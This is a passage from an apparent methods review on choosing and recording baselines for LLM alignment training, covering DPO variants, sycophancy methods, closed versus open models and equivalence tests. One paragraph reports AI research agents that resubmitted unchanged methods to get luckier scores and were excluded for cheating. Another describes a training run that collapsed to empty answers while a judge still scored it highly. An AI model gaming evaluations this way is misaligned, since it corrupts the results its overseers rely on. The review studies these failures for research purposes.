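Li concludes that practitioners can safely use plain DPO and that changes to the loss function are worth about 1 point. The data don't support a figure that small. The 95% confidence interval for ORPO's lead over DPO, calculated from the averages and standard deviations, is about 1.3 to 6.9 points. Widened to allow for 19 comparisons, it is about −2.2 to 10.4, so the experiment is compatible with no gain from ORPO or with a gain of 8 points.

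Even Hinge, whose average is close to DPO's, could be more than 3 points better or worse than DPO. To show that two methods are practically equal, researchers have to decide in advance the largest difference they would ignore, say 1 point, and then collect enough runs for the confidence interval for the difference to lie between −1 and +1.

Li writes that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 1 point. With the spread Li measured for DPO, however, a variant would need a true lead of about 4.6 points to have that chance without the correction, and nearly 8 points with it. The fault in how Li's framework handled seeds makes the measured spreads uncertain.

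The correction is right when someone searches 19 variants for any winner. A researcher who had planned to test only ORPO would not have needed it, and a $p$-value of 0.013 would have been fairly good evidence. Running ORPO and DPO five more times each with new seeds would take little compute and could show whether the lead is real.

### One setting for all variants

Identical conditions can also penalize some methods. Li did not tune the variants separately. In the main comparison, SFT, DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO all used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and the four preference methods also shared a $\beta$ of 0.1. This parameter controls how strongly preferences affect training.

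The same $\beta$ means something different in DPO and SimPO. DPO multiplies it by differences in the total log-probability of an answer, and SimPO by differences in the average log-probability per token. For answers of 100 tokens, each token therefore has a hundredth of the weight in SimPO. SimPO also has a target margin $\gamma$, which Li set to 0.5. The preferred answer $y^+$ reaches the target over the rejected answer $y^-$ when

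$$\beta\left(\frac{\log \pi(y^+)}{|y^+|} - \frac{\log \pi(y^-)}{|y^-|}\right) = \gamma$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability the model gives to an answer and $|y|$ is its length in tokens. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the difference in brackets has to be 5. The tokens of the preferred answer would then have to be, on average, $e^5 \approx 148$ times as probable as those of the rejected one. Few pairs of sensible answers differ that much, so the training keeps pushing them apart long after the model has learned which one is better.

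It is unknown whether a larger $\beta$ would have improved SimPO at this size. Li argues that tuning each variant would probably not change the overall conclusion. But tuning the learning rate alone shrank double-digit differences between LoRA variants to fractions of a point, and Li's records show signs of unsuitable settings. Training was extremely unstable for the BetaDPO variant, and the SPPO variant's loss climbed to 84. The comparison is a good guide for someone who plans to use these settings unchanged, but it is much weaker evidence of what each variant can achieve.

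### Objectives that are the same on paper

Algebra can show that no gain should be expected from some variants. DPO and many related methods score each answer and train the model to increase the difference between the preferred answer's score and the rejected one's. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) presents a procedure that reduces such methods to a standard form. Two methods with the same standard form rank all answers in the same order once training has fully succeeded.

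The simplest case is DPO and SPPO, whose inventors derived it from game theory. DPO's margin is

$$\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy of the starting model. Gaikwad gives SPPO's margin as

$$\beta\log\pi(y^+) - \beta\log\pi(y^-) - \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)$$

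The two expressions are equal because $\log(a/b) = \log a - \log b$. Ten of the 33 methods Gaikwad analysed, including DPO, have DPO's standard form.

GRPO has no such form. It subtracts the average reward of a group of answers from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains only two answers, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6, their normalized rewards differ by 2.0. If the group also contains answers with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2, the difference between the first two falls to about 0.9. The strength of the preference between the same two answers therefore depends on what else the model wrote, which cannot happen in DPO.

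The proof allows equivalent methods to score differently after real training. Gaikwad points out that their gradients can differ in size, so a limited number of steps can lead to different models. SimPO and ORPO share a standard form, yet Li measured them 15.7 points apart. ORPO also trains the model to imitate the preferred answers, as SFT does, and a comparison of margins leaves this out. SFT scored best among the methods without reinforcement learning in Li's main comparison at this size, so this imitation may well account for much of ORPO's lead over SimPO.

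Code can also differ from the published formula. The loss diverged in Li's SPPO runs but apparently not in the DPO runs, which suggests that the two programs were computing different things. If two programs implement the same objective, any lasting difference between their scores must come from settings, faults or noise, so running such a pair is a useful check on a test set-up.

### Random choice as the reference

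Whether a method beats a simple reference can also depend on the judge. An example is the April 2026 comparison in which Oh and colleagues found random choice of training pairs about as good as an elaborate selection rule. They held the prompts, the starting model, the number of labelled pairs and the number of training steps fixed, used three seeds, and measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of the SFT model it started from. These are the results for harmlessness training with GPT-5-mini as the judge:

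| Model | Win rate, random pairs | Win rate, selected pairs | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.06 | +1.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% | +0.33 | +0.79 |

The last two columns give the change in percentage points on seven general benchmarks. Random pairs gave higher win rates for all three models, while selected pairs helped general accuracy slightly more. When the judge was Beaver-7B, a reward model for safety, the win-rate order reversed for Gemma-2B. Selected pairs gave a win rate of 75.9% and random pairs 54.9%, with standard deviations of about 20 points.

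A win rate can rise while a model becomes useless. In one Gemma-2B run with the Beaver judge, the average answer shrank from 206 characters to zero. By step 500, all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%. Using a common starting model and a common judge did not guard against this, because the judge's scores favored empty answers. Oh and colleagues noticed the problem only because they also looked at the general benchmarks and the answers.

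The tests covered one selection rule, on models with at most 7 billion parameters. The results make random choice a necessary reference for anyone who proposes a new rule, but some rules may still beat it.

### AI agents against human researchers

AI agents can now propose and test alignment methods, so researchers need a reference for the agents' work too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures.

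The reference for both groups was the untrained model. If it scores $b$ on a benchmark with a maximum of 1, and a method brings the score to $s$, the method closes a fraction

$$\frac{s - b}{1 - b}$$

of the gap. On one hallucination benchmark, for example, the untrained model scored 0.577, so a method that reached 0.70 would close 29% of the gap. The overall result for a failure is the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, which is zero if a method fails to improve on any one of them.

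Chen and colleagues kept this reference fixed within each failure. The agents' methods and the researchers' ideas started from the same model and went through the same evaluation. The researchers drew the questions for checking general abilities once at random and reused them for every method. The starting model differed between failures (Gemma-2-2B for deception and Qwen3.5-2B for sycophancy, for example), so closing 50% of the gap on one failure is not equivalent to closing 50% on another.

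Even a fixed reference can affect the ranking of methods if its score is wrong. Suppose the untrained model scores 0.5 on each of two benchmarks, method A scores 0.9 and 0.6, and method B scores 0.75 on both. If each method's gain over the untrained model is divided by the largest possible gain, the geometric mean across the two benchmarks is 0.40 for A and 0.50 for B. If a badly chosen prompt had lowered the untrained model's score on the second benchmark to 0.3, the means would be 0.59 for A and 0.57 for B, putting A ahead.

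On all seven failures, the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea. For deception, Anthropic reports 85% for the agents and 20% for the researchers. However, the two groups did not have equal tuning budgets. Each researcher had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods. If 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above their true level on average, by chance alone. Some agents tried to exploit this by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which accounted for 26 of the 39 methods that Chen and colleagues excluded for cheating.

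Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The large gap for deception is unlikely to be luck, but much of it could come from the chance to try again. They also compared 30 teams of agents that started from a human idea with 30 that chose their own direction, giving both groups equal opportunities to iterate. The two groups did about equally well.

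The evidence that the agents' methods improve on the untrained model is stronger. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. However, the check on general abilities was lenient. A method usually passed unless a score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. The ability to follow precise instructions declined for all ten reported methods.

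### Other scales, tasks and training budgets

A common reference ranks methods for one starting model, one set of tests and one amount of training, and the ranking can change if any of these changes. Li repeated part of the DPO study with larger models and got a very different ranking at 7 billion parameters. The last column uses a more lenient rule for finding the final number in an answer.

| Method | 1.5 billion | 7 billion, strict rule | 7 billion, lenient rule |
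|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.36 | 76.42 | 80.29 |
| IPO | 52.24 | 81.35 | 83.09 |
| KTO | 51.15 | 80.21 | 82.49 |
| DPO | 49.08 | 83.85 | 84.99 |
| SimPO | 38.67 | 85.82 | 80.97 |

SimPO goes from last place to first under the strict rule but comes fourth under the lenient rule, so its first-place rank at 7 billion parameters depends on how the harness parses answers. SFT falls from first place to last under both rules.

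Li attributes the new ranking to model size, but the larger models also used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. To rule out LoRA as the cause, Li compared both at 3 billion parameters and found almost no difference. This check is less convincing than it looks because the LoRA scores for SFT and SimPO, 18.04 and 6.90, are identical to those from the original full fine-tuning runs, which would be a strange coincidence. The 7-billion-parameter runs also had no usable variation between seeds, so SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO may be noise.

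The choice of task matters at least as much. At 1.5 billion parameters, the best and worst of five methods were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K, whose training problems were the source of the methods' training data. On MATH, a harder set of 5,000 problems, they were 0.54 points apart, a difference that could be due to chance. On three general reasoning tests, the trained models' averages differed by 0.47 points. None of these tests measures honesty or harmlessness, so the ranking is weak evidence of which method would make a model safer.

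The training budget limits the factuality comparison most clearly for FactGRPO. Amatya and colleagues trained it for 400 steps, 11% of the published number, and say their result is evidence about that reduced budget rather than about the method. FactGRPO's developers, starting from the same Llama model, had reported a 21-point gain in precision on biographies. Nobody has yet repeated their full training run and tested the resulting model against the common reference.

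## How to choose reference methods

A gain usually has several possible explanations, and a single baseline rules out only some of them. The factuality re-test compared every method with the untrained model, so it doesn't show whether a good prompt or a simpler kind of training would have helped as much.

Suppose a laboratory has a new training method for reducing sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It plans to test the method on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with downloadable weights. Five reference methods cover the main rival explanations for any improvement.

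| Reference | Rival explanation | Choice for the sycophancy method |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | the model already resisted pressure this well | Gemma 3 4B as released |
| Better prompting | an instruction would do the same without training | Gemma 3 4B with the best of several prompts |
| Sham version | any further training would have this effect | the same training without its supposed active ingredient |
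| Standard recipe | an ordinary method would do as well if tuned | DPO with its own learning-rate search |
| Strongest published method | something better already exists | BCT, a form of consistency training |

### The unmodified model and its trained rivals

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) provides scores for three of these roles. The scores measure how often a model avoided a wrong answer suggested by the user on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. BCT trains a model to respond to such a prompt as it did when the user suggested no answer. ACT has the same aim but matches the model's internal activations instead of its words. The SFT data contained answers written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model.

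| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 2 27B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 48.9 | 62.1 | 67.8 | 70.4 | 86.0 |
| SFT, old answers | 61.8 | 64.0 | 73.0 | 70.3 | 81.4 |
| DPO | 72.0 | 66.1 | 72.5 | 71.9 | 73.0 |
| ACT | 64.0 | 73.3 | 80.1 | 82.4 | 86.7 |
| BCT | 61.7 | 74.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 89.2 |

The strongest reference method depends on the starting model, so a laboratory should try two or three candidates on its own model before choosing one. On Gemma 3 4B, a new method that scored 72% would beat the untrained model by 10 points and DPO by 6, but score 2 points below BCT. On Gemma 2 2B, the same score would tie with DPO and beat BCT by 10 points.

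The literature has no single ranking of methods. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) splits the training reward into separate terms for resisting pressure and for responding to evidence. It reports reductions in sycophancy of up to 17 points, but on a different test, so nobody can rank its method against BCT from the published numbers. BCT is the reference method here only because it did best among the methods that Irpan and colleagues tried on this model.

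Reference methods may also use different information from the method being tested. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* presents a reward that needs no correct answers. Training with this reward worked about as well as two published methods that train on correct answers, and better than a third, but it used considerably more compute. To measure the effect of doing without correct answers, the study also tested the same reinforcement-learning algorithm with a reward for correctness. The two rewards reduced sycophancy equally well. This comparison is better evidence about the reward than a comparison with methods that differ in several ways at once.

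It also helps to know how much improvement is possible. Irpan and colleagues copied Gemma 2 2B's activations from a neutral question into the model while it processed the same question with a user's suggestion added. The model then avoided the suggestion 86% of the time, 37 percentage points more than the untrained model. DPO improved on the untrained model by 23 points.

### Better prompting

A prompt takes almost no effort to deploy, so a training method is worth using only if it beats a good prompt. In *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in multi-turn conversations, a carefully written system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's message) cut the sycophancy rate from 27.4% to 8.2% for GPT-6-Astra and from 64.4% to 24.9% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

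A carelessly written prompt is a weak control. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), models judged disputes in which one party was the user. Telling Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct not to be sycophantic had little effect, so almost any training method would look good by comparison. The same instruction made GPT-4.1 overcorrect and side against the user.

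The laboratory should therefore write several prompts and choose among them on validation data, as it would choose a learning rate. One prompt could tell the model to rewrite the user's claim as a neutral question. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* reports that earlier researchers found this works better than telling the model not to be sycophantic. ACL Rolling Review, which organizes peer review for the main language-processing conferences, tells reviewers to look out for under-tuned baselines, and its guidelines explicitly include prompts.

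### Less sycophantic or just more stubborn

A program that deleted the user's opinion before the model saw the question would eliminate this kind of sycophancy, but it would also prevent the user from ever correcting the model. All five reference methods therefore need a second score for useful changes in the model's answers.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models questions with a suggested answer that contradicted the model's own. They attributed the suggestion either to the user or to a trustworthy source such as a textbook, and it was right in half of the questions. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and only 27% of the trustworthy source's, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus looks much less sycophantic when only the user's suggestions are counted, but Sonnet distinguished more between the two sources,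 with a gap of 20 points compared with 6 for Opus.

Prompts against sycophancy had the same side effect. They lowered the adoption of both kinds of suggestion, and the two drops were closely correlated (0.87 for the closed models). *FIGS* found a different side effect. A stricter prompt cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy by a further 17.5 points, but the share of replies that failed to acknowledge what the user had disclosed rose by 40.9 points. A new method could easily reduce sycophancy less than that prompt and still be the better choice.

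### The sham version

A sham control keeps every part of the training except the one that is supposed to work. For a method like BCT, the sham would train on the same questions and the same model answers, but without the user's suggestion. If sycophancy fell just as much, the suggestion in the training prompts would not explain the reduction.

Irpan and colleagues did not run a sham control or a prompt-only control. However, SFT of Gemma 3 4B on GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers gained only 1.9 points, while BCT gained 11.9, so simply training the model further is unlikely to explain most of BCT's gain.

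For DPO, one possible sham assigns the labels "preferred" and "rejected" by coin toss. At the start of training, the model is identical to its frozen copy, so a pair of answers $a$ and $b$ pushes the weights in the direction

$$\pm\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla\big[\log\pi(a) - \log\pi(b)\big]$$

with a plus sign if $a$ is labelled as preferred and a minus sign if $b$ is. With random labels, these pushes cancel out on average. The model processes the same text for the same number of steps but gets no consistent signal.

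Because the pushes cancel, the model may hardly change, and the control then can't show whether a large but unrelated change would also reduce sycophancy. Training on consistent preferences about neutral topics tests that. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) used neutral pairs as a sham alongside DPO training against sycophancy. The real training cut the sycophancy rate from 28% to 2% on Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 52% to 28% on Gemma-2-2B. The paper used the sham to check whether training in general altered the model's internal signals of falsehood. A laboratory can use the same kind of sham to test behaviour, by subtracting any drop in the sham model's sycophancy rate from the drop under the real training.

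In reinforcement learning, random rewards can serve as the sham, and in methods that select training pairs, random selection can. Removing one component at a time is a related test, but its results are easy to overgeneralize. The label-free reward in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* has two parts. One rewards answers that are more common than the model predicted, and the other rewards accurate predictions. Without the prediction part, sycophancy did not fall at all, but a different reward that uses no predictions also reduced it. The prediction part is therefore necessary in that reward, but not for reducing sycophancy in general.

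### Which controls a claim needs

Suppose the new method scores 72% on Gemma 3 4B, the sham 63% and the best prompt 71%. The 9-point lead over the sham supports the claim that the active ingredient works, but the 1-point lead over the prompt gives developers little reason to use the method. A paper about how sycophancy arises could need only the sham comparison, while a paper that recommends the method needs comparisons with the prompt, the standard recipe and the strongest rival. ACL Rolling Review similarly tells reviewers not to demand a record score unless the paper claims one.

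### Criteria and how to check them

A simple test of openness is to download the model, disconnect the computer from the internet and run it. In *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, Rogers (2023) also requires that users be allowed to share copies and that the developers document each version's training data. Gemma 3 4B passes the offline test, but Google has not released its training data, so outsiders cannot search it for MMLU questions. A laboratory could repeat its main comparison on one of the Allen Institute's Olmo models, whose training data is public.

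To check that independent implementations agree, the laboratory can train DPO with two libraries that do not share training code. As with the DPO variants, this takes a margin $m$ for differences too small to matter. If the two libraries are truly equal and single runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, an 80% chance that the 90% confidence interval for the difference will stay within the margin requires about

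$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.64 + 1.28)^2\,\sigma^2}{m^2} \approx \frac{17\,\sigma^2}{m^2}$$

runs with each library. With a standard deviation of 1 point and a margin of 2, this is five or six runs each. If the libraries disagree, the laboratory has to find the reason before it can use either as a reference.

Published error bars often leave out the variation between training runs. Irpan and colleagues report a score of 74.0 for BCT on Gemma 3 4B, with a 95% interval from 73.0 to 75.0. They calculated the interval by resampling the test questions, so it accounts for the choice of questions but not for the seed. Its width implies a standard error of about 0.5 points. If seeds added a standard deviation of 2 points, as they did for LoRA in the prompt-safety comparison, the combined standard error would be $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.1$ points, and the interval would be about four times as wide.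 The only remedy is to train with several seeds and publish every score.

We know how a reference method responds to tuning once somebody has searched a range of settings wide enough for the score to fall at both ends. Irpan and colleagues searched learning rates for every method, but for sycophancy they report only the best run, so readers can't tell how quickly DPO's score drops as the learning rate moves away from its best value. They also tried NPO, a relative of DPO that uses only rejected answers, but left it out of their main results because it did not work well after much tuning. They were right to mention this because it warns others against choosing NPO as a reference, although it doesn't show whether the method or their version of it was at fault.

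A reference method also has to use little enough compute for others to rerun it. In the sycophancy example, DPO, BCT and the new method might each need five runs to find a learning rate and five more with different seeds. The sham should use the new method's settings, so it needs only the five runs with different seeds. That makes 35 training runs, or 35 GPU-hours if each takes an hour on one GPU. A laboratory can check this estimate by timing a complete run on hardware that a university group would have. A rival method that takes fifty times as long may still belong in the paper, but would be a poor choice for a reference that everyone is supposed to rerun.

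### Stable references and strong ones

These criteria favour older methods, because researchers need time to learn a method's spread and its faults. But an old method may be easy to beat, and if its data stay fixed, it can become easier to beat as models improve. On Gemma 2 2B, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers worked as well as BCT. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much more capable model, it did 7.8 points worse than BCT and lowered accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions from 90.3% to 66.4%. Flash did 4.6 points better without this fine-tuning than with it, so a new method could beat the SFT reference without improving the model.

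The synthetic-data method in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) avoids part of this problem. It works best after filtering out claims that the model can't correctly label as true or false. Laboratories can all follow this procedure, each filtering the data for its own model.

Reviewers have good reason to ask for a strong baseline, as the history of document retrieval shows. But a method can improve a strong system more than a weaker one, contrary to what some reviewers assume, because the two systems can fail for different reasons. Suppose a strong model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, always because it gives in to the user. A weaker model gets 40 wrong, 5 because it gives in and 35 because it doesn't know the answer. A method that removes all the giving in would gain 20 points on the strong model and 5 on the weak one. BCT and ACT wouldn't fix the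 other 35 errors, since they teach a model to give the same answer under pressure as it would without pressure.

Real gains are not consistently larger or smaller for stronger starting models. SFT on old answers added 5.2 points to Gemma 3 27B but only 1.9 to Gemma 3 4B, which started lower. DPO added 23.1 points to the weakest model's score and lowered the strongest model's score by 13.0. A gain over a strong baseline is good evidence that a method adds something to the best systems available. To predict its effect on other systems, researchers have to test it on several, preferably ones that fail in different ways.

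### Open models and closed ones

The most capable systems would make strong baselines, but they are often closed. Rogers proposed in April 2023 that a model which is not open and reasonably reproducible "cannot be considered a requisite baseline". A model is reasonably reproducible, in her sense, if its developers have published enough code, data and detail for someone with the necessary computers to rebuild it, allowing for some random variation.

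Rogers mainly argues that if a new method beats GPT-4, outsiders can't tell why. The difference could come from the method, the size of the model, its data, its settings or a lucky seed, and outsiders know none of these for GPT-4. They also can't check whether its training data included the test questions. In her view, a closed model's score shows what level is possible but can't serve as a baseline. Her rule is narrower than her essay's title suggests, because it limits what reviewers may demand but doesn't forbid authors to include a closed model. She also calls independent analysis of commercial systems strictly necessary.

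Recent statements mostly support her. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) add that hidden instructions, filters and web search may all affect a hosted product's answers, so its score can't be credited to the language model alone. They conclude that a closed model can prove that something is possible, but is reliable for comparisons only in principle, because no provider they know of guarantees lasting access to exact versions. In *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) urge psychologists to prioritize open models. In *The benefits of open-source AI*, Blankvoort (2026) points to Codex, a programming model that nearly a hundred papers had used before OpenAI announced its withdrawal in March 2023.

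One argument for closed models is that they are often the ones people use. Michaelov and colleagues themselves note that products such as ChatGPT and Gemini have hundreds of millions of users, and that closed models are common in research and, in many cases, becoming more common. Even advocates of open models accept closed ones in some cases. Blankvoort accepts a limited role for research on hosted models, and ACL Rolling Review allows reviewers to request a comparison with a closed model if it bears directly on the paper's claim.

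The sycophancy results strengthen this reply, because DPO showed gains on the open models but a loss on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anyone who claims that a method would make commercial assistants less sycophantic has to test it on one.

How the closed model enters the comparison matters, though. Irpan and colleagues compared Flash after training with Flash before training, so differences in size and original data can't explain the result. But outsiders can't repeat all of that comparison, since ACT needs access to the model's activations. Comparing a trained Gemma with GPT-6-Astra would have the causal problem Rogers describes, and wouldn't show which training method is better. A developer could still use it to learn which of the two systems flatters users less.

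### Reporting a fixed and a current reference

A laboratory can avoid part of both disputes by running two reference methods beside its new method: an open one that stays the same from paper to paper, and the best one available at the time, which may be closed. For example, two hypothetical papers two years apart both use DPO on Gemma 3 4B as the fixed reference, and each applies its new method to the same model.

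| | 2026 paper | 2028 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | 66 | 63 |
| Current reference | 74 | 79 |
| New method | 75 | 80 |
| Gain over the current reference | 1 | 1 |
| Gain over the fixed reference | 9 | 17 |

Each new method is 1 point better than the best alternative of its day, which is what a developer choosing between them needs to know. If the change in test conditions affected all methods equally, the gains over the fixed reference show that the field has advanced by 8 points. The new methods' scores differ by only 5 points because the test became harder in the meantime, as shown by the fixed reference's fall from 66 to 63.

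If the current reference is a hosted model that the provider later withdraws, others can still verify the gain over the fixed reference. Beating the fixed reference doesn't show that a method is worth using, because almost every method will beat it after a few years. Comparing against both references also doesn't explain why a closed model scores as it does. If the new method beats the fixed reference but loses to the closed model, the paper can claim an improvement in training, but not that its assistant is less sycophantic than the closed model.

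## How to record, verify and replace a reference implementation

Once a laboratory has chosen its reference methods, it needs to record exactly what it ran. A good record lets a stranger repeat the run, and lets anyone who learns of a bug in a library check within minutes whether the bug affected the result.

### A complete record

The following record describes a DPO baseline tested on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Most entries come from three runs of plain DPO that Li made in the oxRL framework after fixing the seed fault. An asterisk marks an entry invented to complete the example.

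| Item | Entry | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, hash 9c1e07b4* | the owner replaces the files and keeps the name |
| Training code | oxRL, commit 4f2a91c* | a later repair changes the method |
| Libraries | PyTorch 2.6.0*, DeepSpeed 0.16.4* (ZeRO stage 3), BF16 arithmetic | nobody can tell whether a library fault affected the run |
| Data | preference pairs built from the model's own answers to GSM8K training problems, hash b7d0e15a* | someone cleans or relabels the examples |
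| Data order | list of example numbers for each seed* | the software ignores the seed |
| Hyperparameters | learning rate $10^{-6}$, $\beta = 0.1$, batches of 8, 150 updates, AdamW (0.9, 0.95), weight decay 0.01, cosine schedule with 10% warm-up, 512 tokens | a default changes |
| Search | none* | readers take an untuned method for a tuned one |
| Seeds | 42, 123, 456 | nobody can repeat a particular run |
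| Hardware | one H100 GPU with 80 GB | rounding differences look like a change in the method |
| Harness | Language Model Evaluation Harness 0.4.8*, 8 worked examples, greedy decoding, strict answer matching | a new prompt or parser moves the score |
| Judge | none | the judge's name comes to mean a different model |
| Raw outputs | 1,319 answers per run, each with its question number* | nobody can rescore the answers or pair them |
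| Scores | 49.58, 49.43, 48.22 | an average hides the spread |

A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and in practice it changes whenever the file does. A commit's hash identifies one exact state of the code in the same way.

The record lists the number of updates separately because it is easy to get wrong. Li describes three passes over 400 micro-batches, with each batch of eight prompts collected from eight micro-batches. That gives 3 × 400 / 8 = 150 updates. Someone who overlooked the accumulation would update the weights after every micro-batch, making 1,200 updates.

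A record should give default settings as numbers too. Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues (2026), who developed the alignment toolkit AlignTune, published the settings of two training benchmarks. They list the seed as 42 for one and as "Default" for the other, a DPO run. Readers can identify the second seed only if they know the library version.

Listing every score lets readers calculate the spread. Li reports a standard deviation of 0.61 for the three runs, dividing by the number of runs. The usual sample estimate divides by one less than that number and gives 0.75. In Li's separate comparison of DPO variants, five runs of plain DPO on the same model had a standard deviation of 2.27, and Li doesn't explain why it is so much larger. Until that is explained, it is safer to plan comparisons with this baseline around the larger figure.

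Question numbers are easy to include in the raw outputs but impossible to add later if the answers are out of order. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a paper on when language models should hand a task to an external tool, used 5,000 test items per condition and kept the outcomes for each condition, but did not link them across conditions. This ruled out a paired test, so its claim that two conditions were equivalent rests on three runs.

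### What Open RL Benchmark stores

Records of this kind are practical on a large scale. *Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec et al., 2024) presents a public collection of nearly 25,000 reinforcement-learning runs from a dozen libraries, with about 72,000 hours of tracked running time. For each run, the collection includes all hyperparameters, the seed, the exact library versions and the command that started it, along with measurements taken throughout training, such as rewards, losses and hardware load. For CleanRL runs, a small tool prints the commands that rebuild the software environment, download the code and repeat the run.

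Huang and colleagues used the collection to test a change to PPO. They used stored Stable-Baselines3 runs as the reference and retrieved the code and commands behind them. They changed how the algorithm estimates future rewards and ran the modified version three times on each of 15 tasks. It did worse than the reference on Atari games and about as well on the other tasks. Fixing the library versions removes a major source of drift, but the new runs may have used different hardware, so a few fresh runs of the reference would have made the comparison more reliable.

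They list the lack of version tracking for runs as a limitation. If somebody replaces a faulty run, users need to see which run replaced it and why.

### Testing whether two programs agree

A record can be complete and still describe faulty code. The best way to find out is to run the same method in independent code, and the first checks don't require a full training run. When DPO training starts, the model is identical to its frozen copy, so the margin between the two answers in every pair is zero. The loss is then

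$$-\log \sigma(0) = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With dropout switched off, a clearly different value on the first batch points to a fault. The laboratory can then give both programs the same weights and the same batch, and compare the weights after one update. It should also split the batch into different numbers of micro-batches, which should make no difference beyond rounding. That check would have exposed the DeepSpeed fault that dropped gradients.

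Complete training runs will differ by chance, so comparing them takes a statistical test. The usual significance test is unsuitable because a non-significant result is not evidence of agreement, a point *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* makes for researchers in the natural sciences.

Suppose a laboratory retrains the DPO baseline in another library and gets 48.60, 47.20 and 49.30. The average is 0.71 points below Li's, with a standard error of 0.75 and a $p$-value of 0.40. But the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.3 to +0.9 points, so the second implementation could still be 2 points worse.

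Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes a standard solution, the two one-sided tests. The laboratory first chooses a margin $m$, based on the smallest difference that would matter. It then tries to reject two hypotheses, that the second program is worse by at least $m$ and that it is better by at least $m$. If $d$ is the observed difference and SE its standard error, the test statistics are

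$$t_1 = \frac{d + m}{\text{SE}} \qquad\qquad t_2 = \frac{d - m}{\text{SE}}$$

The programs count as equivalent if $t_1$ is above the critical value and $t_2$ is below its negative. In the example, with a margin of 1 point, $t_1$ is 0.39, $t_2$ is −2.27 and the critical value is 2.13. The laboratory can rule out that the second program is a point better, but not that it is a point worse.

Both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies between $-m$ and $+m$. Each one-sided test has a 5% error rate, which leaves 5% outside the interval at each end. Because both tests must succeed, the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%. With twelve runs of each program, a difference of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.9 would give an interval from −0.93 to +0.33, and the programs would count as equivalent.

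Two settings can be equivalent even when the difference between them is statistically significant. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) compares two learning rates for small language models, using equivalence margins of 1 and 2 points. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the interval for the difference ran from 0.28 to 0.52 points, so the difference is statistically significant but too small to matter by either margin. On SST-2, which tests sentiment classification, the interval ran from 0.67 to 1.01 points, so the two rates are equivalent with the 2-point margin but miss the 1-point margin by 0.01.

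### Choosing the margin and the number of runs

With a result that close, a researcher who had not yet chosen a margin could choose 1.1. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares designs for routing text through the specialized parts of a language model, and its results depend heavily on the margin. With a margin of 0.02 in the loss, five of ten pairs of designs were equivalent, and with 0.03 all ten were. The paper also tested a different kind of router to check that the test could detect a difference. The interval for this router's difference from the best of the other designs ran from −0.041 to −0.025, so it would have counted as equivalent with the largest margin in the paper, 0.05.

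The margin should be smaller than the gains that researchers hope to show over the reference. *The Deterministic Horizon* used 5 points as both its margin and its threshold for an effect, and acknowledges that equivalence within this margin does not rule out an effect of that size. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) set its margin at twice a tolerance measured in its own data. A margin based on measurements is harder to manipulate, but it can be larger than a difference that matters in practice.

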